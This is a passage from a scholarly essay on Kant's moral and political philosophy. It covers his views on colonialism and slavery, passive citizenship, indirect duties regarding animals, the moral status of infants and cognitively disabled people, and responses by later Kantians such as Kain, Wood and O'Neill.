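Kant's tone changes in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), a published essay on how to end war between states. Bowersox prints the relevant passages in English in *Kant's critique of slavery and colonialism (1795)*. Kant calls the injustice of European states abroad horrifying (8:358–359). He says they treated America, the African countries and the Spice Islands as ownerless when they reached them, because they counted the inhabitants as nothing. In India, he says, they brought in soldiers under the pretence of setting up trading posts, and oppression, war and famine followed. He calls the Sugar Islands the place of the cruellest and most calculated slavery, and notes with some satisfaction that they make no real profit.

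Kant condemns these practices under a new heading, cosmopolitan right, which governs how states and foreigners may treat each other. A stranger who arrives peacefully has a right not to be treated with hostility. The inhabitants may still turn him away if doing so would not cause his death. The stranger may visit, but he has no right to settle or conquer.

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) Kant adds that newcomers need a contract to settle on land that others use, and that they may not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance in making it (6:352–353). He rejects the excuse that colonists bring civilization. The peoples he protects include the Khoikhoi, whom he had used in 1755 as an example of dullness, and most of the American nations. A contract requires parties who can understand its terms and bind themselves, so Kant now credited these peoples with more ability to manage their own affairs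 than he had in his notes of the 1780s.

Kant's remarks on slavery are less complete. In drafts for *Toward Perpetual Peace* he describes the trade in Black people as in itself a violation of their hospitality (23:174), but he left this sentence out of the published essay. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he argues that nobody can become a slave by contract, because someone who gave up all his freedom would cease to be a person and so could not be bound by the agreement (6:283, 6:330). This argument works against voluntary slavery, but slave traders took people without their consent. Lu-Adler points out that Kant mentions the people worked to death on the Sugar Islands only to show what an unlimited labour contract would allow. Elsewhere in the book he lists enslaved people, without comment, among the goods traded on the coast of Guinea (6:288).

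The *Metaphysics of Morals* also contains Kant's distinction between active and passive citizens (6:314–315). Active citizens may vote, while passive citizens are protected by the laws but have no part in making them, because they depend on someone else for their living. Kant's examples of passive citizens include apprentices, domestic servants, minors and all women. The test is independence rather than skill in reasoning, so a private tutor fails it however learned he is, while a schoolteacher passes. Kant insists that passive citizens keep their freedom and equality as human beings, and that anyone must be able to work his way up to active citizenship. He gives women no way to do so, and in the *Anthropology* he explains their place in the household by nature's purposes. In his theory, women are therefore persons to whom duties are owed, but men may permanently exclude them from lawmaking.

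The published *Anthropology* of 1798 has a section on the character of the races (7:320), but it omits the ranking found in the lecture notes. Kant refers to a book by Christoph Girtanner, who had developed Kant's theory of race, and spends the section's one paragraph mainly on variety within a single race. In his own preface, Kant says that knowledge of the races does not yet belong to a study of what human beings can make of themselves. Kleingeld takes the omission as a sign that he had dropped the ranking and kept race only as a physical category. Other scholars doubt that he changed his mind, partly because he never withdrew his earlier statements. Lu-Adler notes that Girtanner's book contains similar claims, and that a reprint of the 1788 essay appeared in 1799 with its remarks about Black people and Indigenous Americans unchanged.

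## Kant's indirect duties regarding animals and the first objections

The *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in which Kant required European settlers to make contracts with the Khoikhoi, also contains the only rules he published on the treatment of animals. He forbids cruelty to animals but holds that nobody owes this restraint to the animals themselves. A man who tortures a dog wrongs himself rather than the dog. Philosophers call this an indirect duty, meaning a duty regarding one being that is owed to someone other than that being. Kant's rules therefore give a fair idea of how he thinks people should treat a being that his criterion classes as a thing.

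### Animals as analogues of humanity

Kant first set out the doctrine in his ethics lectures. The best-known student notes carry the name of Georg Ludwig Collins, who attended the course in the winter of 1784–85. But Sargentis's *Kant on our duties regarding animals* explains that the text probably goes back to lectures of about 1775, and that students kept copying notes from them for years.

Kant taught from a textbook by Alexander Baumgarten, who listed duties to beings beneath us and beings above us. Kant told his students that we have no direct duties to animals, because they are not conscious of themselves and exist only as means to an end, which is man (27:458–459). He also said that we know nothing about spirits and should have no dealings with them.

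Kant still thought that people were not free to treat animals as they liked, because animal behaviour is analogous to human behaviour. His example is a dog that has served its master long and faithfully. Such service would earn a human servant a reward, so the master should keep the dog until it dies, even when it is too old to work. A master who shoots it "does not fail in his duty to the dog, for the dog cannot judge", but he damages his own humane feeling, which he ought to show towards other people.

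In the *Prolegomena* (4:357), Kant defines an analogy as a perfect likeness between two relations, even if the things related are quite unlike. For example, a nest is related to a bird's instinct as a house is to a builder's reason, although instinct and reason are different in kind. Kant used such analogies against Descartes, who thought animals were machines. As Sargentis points out, Kant inferred from animals' behaviour that they act on representations, or ideas of things, much as people do.

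In the lectures, Kant also makes a simpler argument about habit: someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with people. He cites William Hogarth's engravings *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751). In his description, a child pinches the tail of a dog or cat, a grown man drives his cart over a child, and the series ends in murder. He adds that butchers and doctors in England do not sit on juries, because the sight of death has hardened them. Kant thinks kindness also forms a habit, and he praises the philosopher Leibniz for putting a tiny worm back on its leaf after observing it.

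### Whose will can bind a person

By 1797 Kant had a more rigorous argument (6:442). To have a duty to someone, he says, is to be morally constrained by that being's will. If a woman owes her neighbour money, his will binds hers, and he can insist on payment or release her from the debt. Only a person has a will that can impose an obligation, so she can have duties only to persons. She must also be able to encounter the person in experience. Kant adds the factual claim that human beings are the only beings we know of who can obligate others or be obligated. He concludes that human beings have duties only to human beings.

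Baranzke (2004) explains in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* that the two conditions exclude different beings. Animals fail the first because they have no will of the right kind. God and angels fail the second because nobody meets them in experience, and Kant accordingly treats even the duty of religion as one that people owe to themselves. The exclusion of angels is provisional. If humans met a rational being of another species, it would satisfy both conditions, and they would have direct duties to it.

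Kant also argues that people believe they owe things to animals because they mistake a duty with regard to a being for a duty to that being. He calls this confusion an amphiboly, a term he had used in the *Critique of Pure Reason* for mixing up objects of pure thought with objects of experience. Broadie and Pybus (1974) illustrate the difference in *Kant's Treatment of Animals* with a borrowed book. Someone who agrees to return the book undamaged has a duty with regard to the book, but owes it to the lender. The mistake is easier to make with a dog. Sargentis suggests that the same analogies that make kindness to a dog good practice also tempt its master to think that he owes the kindness to the dog.

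This argument depends mainly on its first premise, that a duty to a being just is constraint by that being's will. If so, no amount of suffering could give an animal a claim on anyone. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, accepts that animals cannot bind us, but denies that anything follows about their value or about how people may treat them. He compares them to the passive citizens of Kant's political theory, who have no part in making the laws but still enjoy their protection. The comparison is imperfect, because passive citizens are persons and can bind others morally.

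Camenzind nevertheless seems right that the argument proves less than Kant needs. Even if it shows that nobody can owe anything to a sheep, it does not show that people may use the sheep merely as a means. Kant relies on the *Groundwork* for that conclusion, but he does little there to defend his claim that beings without reason are things.

### What Kant required and allowed

Kant's rules on animals follow in the next section of the book (6:443):

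- People may kill animals, provided they do it quickly and without pain.
- They may put animals to work, but not beyond the animals' strength. Kant remarks that people have to submit to such work too.
- They may not perform agonizing experiments "for the sake of mere speculation" if they could reach the same end without them.
- They should feel gratitude to an old horse or dog for its long service, as if it were a member of the household.

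Kant has a similar rule for lifeless nature, in which he includes plants. He thinks someone who wantonly destroys beautiful crystals weakens their own disposition to love a thing without wanting to use it.

These were humane rules for the time, and Camenzind thinks the one about gratitude is more demanding than any current animal welfare law. He also compares the rule on experiments with the "3Rs", which William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959. Under the 3Rs, researchers should replace animals where they can, use fewer of them, and hurt them less.

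Kant's rule on experiments still permits a great deal. In the lectures he says that vivisectionists certainly act cruelly, but that their praiseworthy aim justifies it, since people must regard animals as their instruments. He considers only cruelty for sport inexcusable. A utilitarian such as Peter Singer would also ask whether the benefit to humans outweighed the animals' pain. Camenzind points out that Kant's rule doesn't require this comparison. Under the rule, a researcher must look for a gentler method, but if there isn't one and the aim is serious, the animal's pain is not in itself a reason against the experiment. The rights theorist Tom Regan disagrees with Kant more sharply, arguing that animals have a right to life, so even painless slaughter is wrong.

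### A duty to oneself

Kant says that cruelty to animals goes against a person's duty to himself because it dulls his sympathy with their pain and gradually destroys an inborn predisposition that helps people treat each other morally. The person owes this duty to himself, but Kant's reason for it involves other people, and readers disagree about what makes the cruelty wrong.

On the most common reading of Kant, cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people more likely to mistreat each other. Svoboda, in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, objects that this would turn Kant's duty into mere advice. Kant describes a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to suffering, yet helps others because it is his duty. If this man can fulfill all his duties to other people, then losing one's sympathy makes those duties harder to fulfill but does not itself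 violate them. Svoboda therefore grounds indirect duties in the duty to perfect oneself morally. That duty requires people to cultivate virtues such as benevolence, and anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm does the opposite. Svoboda counts harm as unnecessary if its purpose is trivial or if some reasonable and less harmful means would achieve it.

Baranzke thinks the duty is stricter than this. Kant places it among the perfect duties to oneself, which forbid particular acts, such as lying. Imperfect duties, such as self-improvement, require people to adopt an aim but leave them some choice in how to pursue it. Kant also held that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all, since other people can bind me only through my own reason. Baranzke argues that by putting cruelty to animals in this class, Kant was treating it as a serious matter.

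The arrangement of the book supports Baranzke's reading, but the reason Kant gives does not fit that reading well. Kant condemns cruelty because it dulls a feeling, but he does not condemn lying because it makes liars worse at telling the truth. Baranzke's reading also makes Kant's tolerance of useful vivisection hard to explain, because a good purpose does not normally excuse breaking a perfect duty. Camenzind has argued elsewhere that Kant should have condemned agonizing experiments even when they serve a purpose that morality requires.

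Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, takes a more deflationary view, concluding that indirect duties are duties "only in a manner of speaking". Suppose I owe you money and can repay you only by cheque. I then have an indirect duty to write the cheque, but writing it is morally good only as a way of paying my debt. Likewise, on Kant's account, sparing a dog pain is morally good only as a way of looking after one's own moral character.

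One might also object that a person could release himself from a duty to himself, just as a creditor can cancel a debt. Kant replies that each human being is both a rational lawgiver and a natural being with inclinations. The lawgiver binds the natural being, who has no authority to release himself. The duty therefore holds even when a person would like to drop it, though the animal has no authority over it.

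### Schopenhauer's objection

In *On the Basis of Morality*, the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1840) calls Kant's statements about animals "revolting and abominable" and considers Kant's doctrine an outrage against genuine morality. If Kant is right, he says, people should pity animals only as practice for pitying human beings. Schopenhauer based his own ethics on compassion, and he thought it a strength of this theory that it also protects animals.

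Baranzke partly defends Kant by pointing out that he treats sympathy for human beings in much the same way as sympathy for animals. Kant says that people have an indirect duty to cultivate their compassionate feelings as means to active help (6:457). But he thinks a doctor must also respect her patient as a person, whereas a vet has no such duty to a horse. Schopenhauer could accept everything Baranzke says about sympathy and still object that, on Kant's view, the horse has no claim.

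Cholbi (2014), in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*, argues that Kant has the explanation backwards. Kant thinks cruelty to animals is wrong because it corrupts or misuses the cruel person's moral capacities. Cholbi replies that cruelty misuses those capacities because it wrongs the animal. This is the most damaging version of the complaint, since it is hard to see why ignoring a dog's pain should degrade a person unless he ought to have minded it. Kant can answer that sympathy for animals is useful in dealing with people, but he is then relying on the argument about habit again.

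### Why using animals should harden anyone

Broadie and Pybus raised a different problem in 1974. They argued that Kant excludes animals from direct moral concern and then tries to bring them back with a conclusion that does not follow from his own premises. As they read him, he says that using animals as means leads people to use human beings merely as means. But he also says that animals are things, which people should use as means. To explain why using animals has this effect and using tools does not, he would need a morally relevant difference between them. The only one he recognizes is reason, which he thinks animals lack. So his argument must apply to everything without reason, and using a hammer should lead a carpenter to use his apprentice merely as a means. People would then have an indirect duty never to use anything, which Broadie and Pybus considered absurd and contrary to Kant's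 principle that whoever wills an end wills the means to it.

Regan replied in 1976 that Broadie and Pybus had confused using an animal with maltreating it. They quote his objection in their 1978 rejoinder. Kant never says that people should avoid using animals as means, and he plainly allows riding horses and eating beef. He says that people should not maltreat animals, because in doing so they treat, or risk treating, rationality in themselves or others as a mere means.

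Regan is right about the text, but Kant still has to say what makes it possible to maltreat an animal but not a hammer. The obvious answer is that animals suffer, and Cholbi identifies this as the feature that separates them from stones in Kant's account. A man who flogs a horse has to ignore its pain, and he may find this easier each time, while a carpenter using a hammer has no pain to ignore. This is enough to explain why flogging might harden people and carpentry might not, even if suffering gives the horse no moral claim. Broadie and Pybus seem to have assumed that two things can affect people differently only if there is a morally relevant difference between them. That assumption is doubtful, and their argument fails without it.

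Kant's remark about English juries is a bigger problem for Regan's reply. Kant thinks that their work hardens both butchers and doctors, even though he permits quick slaughter and treating the dying is admirable. If he is right, work can harden people without involving maltreatment, so he would need another reason to forbid cruelty while permitting slaughter.

Broadie and Pybus's second objection is stronger. Kant says that moral duties hold for every rational being, but the claim that cruelty hardens people is about human psychology, and he offers little evidence for it. Broadie and Pybus argue that he could not rely on the test of universal law either, because a world where everyone treats animals as though they could not suffer involves no contradiction. In *Kant and Direct Duties* (1981), they later proposed revising Kant's theory, as many Kantians have done since.

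*Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004), a doctoral dissertation, adds a related criticism that Kant encourages people to exploit an analogy between animals and humans that he considers mistaken, when he should have told them to stop drawing it. Kant has an answer in the case of pain. A dog's pain is real, so a person who feels for the dog is mistaken only if he concludes that he owes it something.

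The answer works less well for gratitude. Korsgaard doubts that anyone can be sincerely grateful to a creature he believes has no moral claim on him. Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, replies that Kant could ask for quasi-gratitude, the feeling without the judgement, but thinks this only shows how ugly the view is. For example, an owner would give his old horse a pasture and feel warmly towards it while reminding himself that he owed it nothing.

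Timmermann offers a way to keep the structure of Kant's theory without this coldness. Suppose you promise a neighbour to look after her small daughter for the afternoon. You owe this to the neighbour, but you should be thinking about the child. In the same way, a person might owe it to himself to treat animals well, and yet the animals' pain could matter directly to what he should do. Timmermann accepts this, and so goes further than Kant. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, partly because the child will one day be a person herself. Another difference is that you would still have to treat the child decently if the neighbour stopped caring about her, whereas a horse has no claim of its own if the duty to oneself no longer holds.

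### When the protection lapses

The duty to oneself might not rule out all cruelty to animals. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined someone who distinguishes so firmly between humans and animals that his cruelty to animals never affects how he treats people. Birch thinks Kant can reply that this man still wrongs himself by failing to cultivate his empathy. But Birch adds a harder case for Kant, that of people who are incapable of developing empathy. They cannot erode their empathy by torturing an animal, so on Kant's argument they seem to violate no duty by doing so.

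In an example that Timmermann discusses, Allen Wood imagines that torturing puppies and kittens makes people kinder to each other, perhaps because it lets them vent their aggression. Kant's argument would then apparently make it a duty to torture the animals.

Human psychology is probably not like that. Cholbi cites research on children and adolescents in which cruelty to animals predicts later violence and crime, and says that it vindicates Kant. The research does support Kant, but he needs the cruelty to cause the later violence, not just predict it. A violent child may hurt animals first because they are within reach. In that case the cruelty would be an early symptom of his violence rather than a cause, and stopping it would protect animals but not people.

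Svoboda's version is less vulnerable to such findings, because it treats knowingly causing unnecessary harm as wrong whether or not the person later hurts people. However, it still assumes that causing such harm erodes virtue, and it protects animals only from harm that no serious human purpose requires. Kant's own rules restrict how people may kill animals, but they don't require anyone to let an animal live, except for an old horse or dog that has served its owner.

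Enforcing these duties is also a problem. Kant discusses animals in his theory of virtue, not in his theory of right, which covers the duties that a state may compel people to perform. Timmermann asks whether the state could intervene at all if a cruel owner violates only a duty to himself. Baranzke reports that Kant's remarks inspired the first German animal protection laws in the nineteenth century, but that lawmakers adopted the argument that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to humans, not the argument about duties to oneself. Legislators who accept only the first argument have no reason to ban cruelty to animals that never leads to cruelty to humans.

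A farmer could follow all of Kant's rules on animals and still slaughter his whole flock every autumn. Kant denied that any higher being may treat humans as humans treat sheep, but one that did so under the same rules could put people to work within their strength and kill them painlessly whenever it chose. Even the ban on cruelty would apply only if this being had sympathetic feelings that cruelty could dull. A rational being might have none, since Kant describes sympathy as a natural predisposition in human beings and does not derive it from reason.

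## Infants and cognitively disabled people in Kant's late works

In his late works, Kant calls children persons and writes as if every human being had dignity. But he grounds dignity in reason, and newborns, like animals, cannot set themselves ends through reason. If personhood depended only on what a being can do now, newborns would be things, with no more protection than Kant gives to animals. He therefore needs some way to credit reason to human beings who show no sign of it.

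Kant could answer doubts about most newborns by pointing out that they will learn to reason, but this answer fails for people who never will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cognitive disability uses "radical cognitive disability" for conditions that limit or prevent the development of attributes thought to confer full moral status, such as self-consciousness or practical reasoning. In *¿Sólo los humanos racionales poseen dignidad?*, Ibáñez and Orozco (2025) mention anencephaly, in which most of the brain fails to form, and early accidents that cause a permanent coma, and they note that Kant never directly discussed the dignity of such people. Tom Regan, Allen Wood and Jeff McMahan are among the philosophers who have objected that these people lack the attribute on which Kant's argument rests.

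### What parents owe a child

Kant's main discussion of the standing of children is in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:280–281), where he asks why parents must look after them. He starts from the claim that parents beget a person, a being endowed with freedom. Because nobody can conceive how a physical operation could produce such a being, he says, we should for practical purposes regard procreation as an act by which parents bring a person into the world without its consent and on their own initiative. They must therefore make the child content with its condition as far as they can. They may not destroy it as though they had manufactured it or owned it, and they may not abandon it to chance.

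Parents owe this care to the child, who has a right to it from the start, whereas the master of an old dog has a duty only to himself to treat it kindly. Kant does not say here that the child will one day think or choose. Ibáñez and Orozco suspect that he had ordinary children in mind and saw no need to say so, which is plausible.

In an unusual reading of the passage, *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties* (2016) treats the duty to make a child happy as improvised compensation for the parents' guilt, since they created a person, and with her a need for happiness, without her consent. On this reading, Kant's remarks imply an ethical case against having children at all, though his view of nature's purposes keeps him from drawing that conclusion. Whether or not parents should feel guilty, the appeal to consent presupposes that the child is a person. Nobody thinks a shepherd needs an unborn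 lamb's consent before breeding his ewes. The passage therefore shows what follows from a child's being a person, but the reason for calling the child a person has to come from elsewhere.

In the *Anthropology* (7:127), Kant says that a human being is a person because he can have the "I" among his representations. Kant holds that this is true even of someone who cannot yet say "I", because he already has it in thought. He then observes that a child who speaks fairly well may take another year to start using the word. Until then, the child refers to himself in the third person, as in "Karl wants to eat". Once he starts saying "I", he never goes back. Kant likens the change to a light going on, and says that the child only felt himself before but now thinks himself.

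These remarks don't fit together well. If Karl only felt himself before he said "I", he did not yet have the "I" in thought, and Kant's reason for calling him a person doesn't seem to apply. Ibáñez and Orozco resolve this by treating young children as persons in progress, whose potential ensures that they will come to think. They note that a similar argument covers adults who are asleep or drunk, but admit that the argument from potential does not cover a child who will never think "I".

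### The child born outside marriage

Later in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:336), Kant seems to take back what he said about children. He writes that a child born outside marriage has stolen into the commonwealth "like contraband merchandise", so the commonwealth can ignore its existence and its annihilation. Thorpe quotes these lines in a footnote to *Kant, Guyer, and Tomasello on the Capacity to Recognize the Humanity of Others* and adds only that no one is perfect.

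Kant thinks murderers deserve the death penalty, but he doubts whether the state may impose it in two cases where people kill for the sake of honour: an unmarried mother who kills her newborn to escape disgrace, and a soldier who kills a comrade in a duel. No decree, Kant says, can remove the mother's shame or the reputation for cowardice the soldier would get if he refused to fight. He still considers both killings punishable and keeps the principle that unlawful killing deserves death. He blames the difficulty on legislation that is still too barbarous to bring people's sense of honour into line with the law.

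In context, Kant is asking how far the state's authority reaches, not whether the child is a person. People who live under no government are still persons in his theory, and killing the child could not be homicide if the child were a thing. The line about contraband could even be read as a description of how a society obsessed with honour sees the child. That reading would suit his complaint about barbarous laws, but Kant doesn't present the line as somebody else's opinion.

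Even on the most charitable reading, Kant's passage on the child born outside marriage conflicts with his account of parents' duties. In that account, parents are responsible for having brought a child into the world without its consent, but in this passage Kant describes the child as having smuggled itself in. His argument about consent applies to any act of procreation, whether or not the parents are married, so he had no good reason to let the state ignore this child.

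### Severe mental deficiency

Kant's remarks on mental disability come from his anthropology rather than his ethics. Thomason (2021) explains in *The Philosopher's Medicine of the Mind* that Kant divides defects of the cognitive faculty into deficiencies and illnesses (7:202), though he was never very strict about his categories. He was fairly humane about the illnesses. In a 1764 essay, he rejected the common belief that people go mad from pride, love or too much reflection. He thought the disorder began in the body, and that observers mistook its first symptoms for its cause. He also called it unkind to reproach people for this misfortune.

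Medjie (2025), in *Kant's End-in-Itself*, takes derangement to be the nearest thing in Kant to a permanent incapacity for reason. This seems to be the wrong category, because on Kant's account a deranged person still thinks, though their thoughts follow a rule of their own that conflicts with experience. What he calls idiocy, which he counts as a deficiency (7:212), is the closer match. He describes people whose minds are not sufficient even for an animal's use of its vital powers, such as the "cretins" of the Swiss canton of Valais, whose disability doctors now trace to a lack of iodine. Others, he says, can just about copy mechanical work that animals could also do, such as digging. He says one should call this condition soullessness (*Seelenlosigkeit*) rather than an illness of the soul.

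The remark is more likely a play on the German word for mental illness, *Seelenkrankheit* (sickness of the soul), than a literal claim that these people lack whatever makes a human being a person. Kant draws no practical conclusion from it, such as that others may use these people as they please. In the 1764 essay, he wrote that the same condition never lets the unfortunate person leave the state of childhood. That comparison is more favourable to them, since Kant counts children as persons. Neither remark is an argument, and the *Anthropology* does not explain why these people have dignity.

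### Kain's reconstruction

In 2009 the Kant scholar Patrick Kain argued that Kant's theories of biology and psychology, together with his view of where freedom comes from, gave him a principled basis for granting moral status to all human beings.

The biological part relies on predispositions. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (5:423), Kant favours the view that an embryo's parts form gradually, directed by predispositions inherited from its parents. He counts humanity and personality among the predispositions of human nature, so a human being who never reasons would still, unlike a sheep, have the predisposition to reason, but some accident of the body would have kept it from developing.

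The other part starts from Kant's claim that no physical operation can produce a free being. In a footnote to the passage on parents, Kant adds that we cannot even comprehend how God could create one. Kain also draws on Kant's lectures on ethics and metaphysics, where, according to Ibáñez and Orozco, he finds a preference for the view that human souls exist before their bodies, and perhaps that God created them all when he created the world. Kain offers this as a hypothesis about what Kant believed. If it is right, a congenital disease or an injury at birth can prevent a person from showing freedom but cannot remove it, because the body never produced it.

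Kain's reading explains why Kant saw no difficulty in moving between "rational being" and "human being". It also lets the farmer distinguish his daughter from the lamb without relying on what either of them can do. For a healthy infant, the predisposition is enough, since it will develop. For someone whose brain will never support thought, one may doubt whether a predisposition that cannot develop amounts to being "capable of morality", the phrase Kant uses in the *Groundwork*. The claim about freedom removes that doubt, since it implies that no brain damage can take the capacity away. The case for counting permanently disabled people as persons therefore depends on the claim about freedom, which is the more speculative half of the argument.

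### The price of the argument

Ibáñez and Orozco object that the argument commits Kant to a dualism of soul and body. He might consider this dualism reasonable, but by the standards of his own *Critique of Pure Reason*, nobody can know it to be true. They also worry that the argument would create duties to rational beings without bodies. Kant can answer this worry, because he says that people can have duties only to persons whom they meet in experience (6:442). He has no comparable answer to the objection about dualism. He can say that we must assume freedom for practical purposes, but each of us makes that assumption when deciding how to act, and someone in a permanent coma makes no such decisions.

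A modern reader who wanted to keep Kant's predispositions without the souls would naturally substitute the genes that guide the growth of a human brain. Moral status would then depend on the cause of a disability, which is surely irrelevant to how anyone should treat a disabled person. A girl who lost oxygen during birth has those genes, so she would be a person, but a girl whose disability is genetic might lack some of them and so would not be one. Kant avoids this result by assigning the same predispositions to everyone of human descent and treating every departure as a failure to develop them. Modern biology does not recognize such a fixed endowment.

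Basing personhood on predispositions also protects people less than one might hope, since Kant ranked the races even though he thought they all had the same germs (*Keime*).

The argument also applies to embryos. If a human being is a person as soon as the organism exists, then destroying an embryo for its stem cells uses a person merely as a means. The physician Fuat Oduncu opposed embryonic stem cell research on this ground. *Are Human Embryos Kantian Persons* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Kant's remarks on procreation. It argues that if nobody can understand how a physical operation generates a person, nobody is entitled to say that conception does.

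This is a good reply to the claim that conception causes a person to exist. It is less effective against the claim that a person is present from conception, whatever the cause, and Kant does call what parents beget a person. But his premise that freedom has no natural origin does not support that date either. An embryo can split into twins for about two weeks after fertilization, and if the premise is true, no observation could show when one or two free beings were present. Kant's metaphysics seems to leave no way to date the beginning of a person's life. The embryo's status would not settle the question of abortion either, because a law that forces a woman to continue a pregnancy may itself treat her merely as a means.

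### Dignity without individual reason

Ibáñez and Orozco propose basing dignity on membership in the human species, which removes the need for a pre-existing soul. They start from *Idea for a Universal History*, where Kant says that the human predispositions for the use of reason will develop fully only in the species, not in the individual (8:18). They argue that nobody discovers morality alone, just as nobody learns a language alone. In their view, bringing moral order into the world is a task for humanity as a whole, and people develop the capacities it needs partly through dealing with those who cannot reason, such as small children and old people with dementia. Radically disabled people share the dignity of the species because they belong to it, and they have a claim to protection but no duties.

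The paper presents this as a conceptual reconstruction and does not claim that it is conclusive. It also considers the objection that the reconstruction derives a value from a biological fact. Its reply, which seems fair, is that "this individual is a person, so he deserves respect" combines fact and value in the same way, so the objection would count equally against the usual individualist reading of Kant.

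A more serious gap is that, even if only the species can complete the work of reason, it does not follow that every member has whatever worth the work confers, including members who can take no part in it. An orchestra can play a symphony that no single musician could play, but merely joining it gives no one musical skill. In his remark about the species, Kant was explaining why reason takes many generations to develop, not discussing who counts as a person. Defenders of the proposal also have to explain why belonging to the human species matters when the *Groundwork* says that the moral law holds for humans only because they are rational. The proposal does describe something true about how people learn to be moral, but this makes cognitively disabled people valuable to others rather than ends in themselves.

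Medjie instead accepts the exclusion, arguing that people who permanently lack reason are not ends in themselves on the readings of "humanity" that Korsgaard, Wood and Dean defend. Medjie says these interpreters assume without argument that such people deserve respect, and tries to supply the argument. In Medjie's view, these people have part of a will because they can make choices prompted by sensuous inclination. This entitles them to a lesser degree of dignity, but a higher one than any owed to animals.

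Kant, however, calls choice determined by inclination alone "animal choice" (6:213). If having it gives a human being some dignity, it should give a dog just as much. Medjie needs a further reason to place the human higher and appeals to a relation between such people and rational nature, but this again raises the question of why that relation should count. A lesser dignity is also hard to reconcile with the idea that dignity is a worth beyond all comparison. Of these proposals, Kain's comes closest to what Kant probably believed, but it also requires a modern reader to accept the most.

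### By what signs?

If Kain is right that a person is a being with freedom or an inborn basis for it, we need to explain how anyone can know which other beings are persons. Nobody can observe freedom. Each of us has grounds to think ourselves free when we deliberate, but those grounds are available only from the first-person perspective.

Thorpe discusses an answer from the Kant scholar Paul Guyer, who suggests an argument from analogy. I know how my thoughts and feelings go with the movements of my body, I see another body behave in similar ways, and I infer a similar mind. This inference is probable at best, so Guyer adds a wager. Mistreating a free being would be so grave an error that even the possibility that others are free makes it rational to treat them as free.

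Thorpe doubts that people reason like this. Someone who hears a baby scream hears a cry for help, without first comparing the baby with herself and concluding that it needs something. Thorpe also thinks the analogy explains cruelty badly. The members of the Nazi killing squads who shot Jews at close range apparently worked for only an hour at a time, and their superiors gave them plenty of alcohol. The killing should have been easier for them if they had only needed to reject a probabilistic inference. Thorpe concludes that they were shutting out something they could not help perceiving.

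Thorpe calls the alternative moral reliabilism. On this view, people have a natural ability, something like perception, to pick out the beings they owe respect. Nobody can prove that this ability is reliable, but morality would be empty if it were not, so we must assume that it is, much as Kant thinks we must assume other things that morality needs. The ability detects an invitation to interact on terms of mutual respect. Thorpe identifies this with the capacity for shared cooperative activity, in which two partners each want to do something together and adjust to each other.

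The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues found that this capacity develops between about six months and two years of age. In one set of tasks, an adult stopped midway through a joint activity. Every child tried at least once to draw the adult back in, but no chimpanzee did. Some primatologists dispute the conclusion that only humans cooperate in this sense. Thorpe concludes from these findings that a being can meet the Kantian standard before it can talk. The findings also count against the argument from analogy, since children cooperate before they can reason by complex analogy.

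Thorpe's account of how people ordinarily recognize each other is much more convincing than Guyer's, but it deals less well with infants and cognitively disabled people, whose status raised the problem in the first place. A newborn cannot yet cooperate in Tomasello's sense, although research that Thorpe cites shows that it can already tell its mother's face from a stranger's. Kant's claim about what parents beget covers the newborn, but Thorpe's criterion does so only if a future capacity to cooperate is enough. Thorpe also accepts that being human in the moral sense may come in degrees, since a severely autistic adult may manage some kinds of cooperation but not those that need language. Kant would have resisted this with good reason, because if respect is owed in proportion to the kinds of cooperation a being can manage, someone capable of more complex kinds could claim more respect.

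People can also misjudge whether a being can cooperate. On Thorpe's view, the only way to find out is to try. When the attempt fails, the fault may lie with the person who tried. According to the Stanford entry, even direct tests can miss unusual and nonverbal forms of thinking, and it is very hard to infer a missing capacity from missing behaviour or brain activity, except possibly in extreme cases such as anencephaly. The philosopher Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that any human being is radically disabled in the entry's sense. McMahan replies that some very probably are, because the brain develops continuously and its development can stop at any point. Both could be right for practical purposes, since McMahan's argument makes it likely that such people exist but doesn't establish that any particular patient is one of them.

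Guyer's wager works better in these cases than Thorpe's appeal to perception because it does not require detecting an invitation from the other person. A nurse who has had no response from a patient for years can still admit that she could be wrong about him, and treat him as a person for that reason. But if the bare possibility of freedom is enough, anyone who accepts the wager must also explain how they ruled out that possibility for animals such as sheep.

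## Kantian attempts to include animals and non-rational humans, 1998 to 2025

Kain argued that Kant counts all infants and disabled people as persons, so Kantian ethics protects them. Since 1998, several other philosophers have asked how Kantian ethics could protect beings that are not persons, including animals. Their proposals differ in which beings they include and in whether those beings have the same status as persons or a lesser one.

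### Respect for fragments of reason

Allen Wood and Onora O'Neill took up the question in a pair of papers, *Kant on Duties Regarding Nonrational Nature* (1998). Wood defends most of Kant's conclusions about how people should treat animals but criticizes how Kant reaches them. He traces the problem to what he calls the personification principle, the assumption that people can respect rational nature only by respecting it in someone's person, so every duty must be a duty to a person. The Formula of Humanity contains this assumption because it requires people to treat humanity as an end in their own person or in the person of another, and Wood would drop those references to persons.

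Wood thinks people would then have to respect rational nature "in the abstract", including fragments of it and the conditions it depends on, in beings that are not persons. A three-year-old who looks for more bricks to make her tower taller has fragments of reason, because she has an end and finds means to it, though she can't yet ask whether the end is worth pursuing. He considers the point hardest to deny for small children and for people whose impairments temporarily or permanently remove the capacity to set ends through reason. He extends it to animals because, as Cholbi reports, he thinks they have part of the "infrastructure" of rational nature.

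Wood's proposal therefore includes many beings, but the status it gives them is less clear. If a fragment of reason deserved as much respect as the whole, a dog would have the standing of a person. If respect instead depended on how much reason a being had, those without full rational capacity would be ranked by degree, and a clever ape might rank above a severely disabled child.

O'Neill, a British Kant scholar, is more cautious than Wood about animals. She doubts that Kant's argument for the unconditional value of rational beings can readily show that all animals have such value, or that they have rights. But she denies that Kant saw animals as mere items for use, since his indirect duties protect their welfare. She thinks Kantians can accept similar duties regarding species, habitats and biodiversity. Her account therefore covers even more of nature than Wood's, but the duties are not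 owed to the animals, species or habitats themselves.

### Kahn's objections

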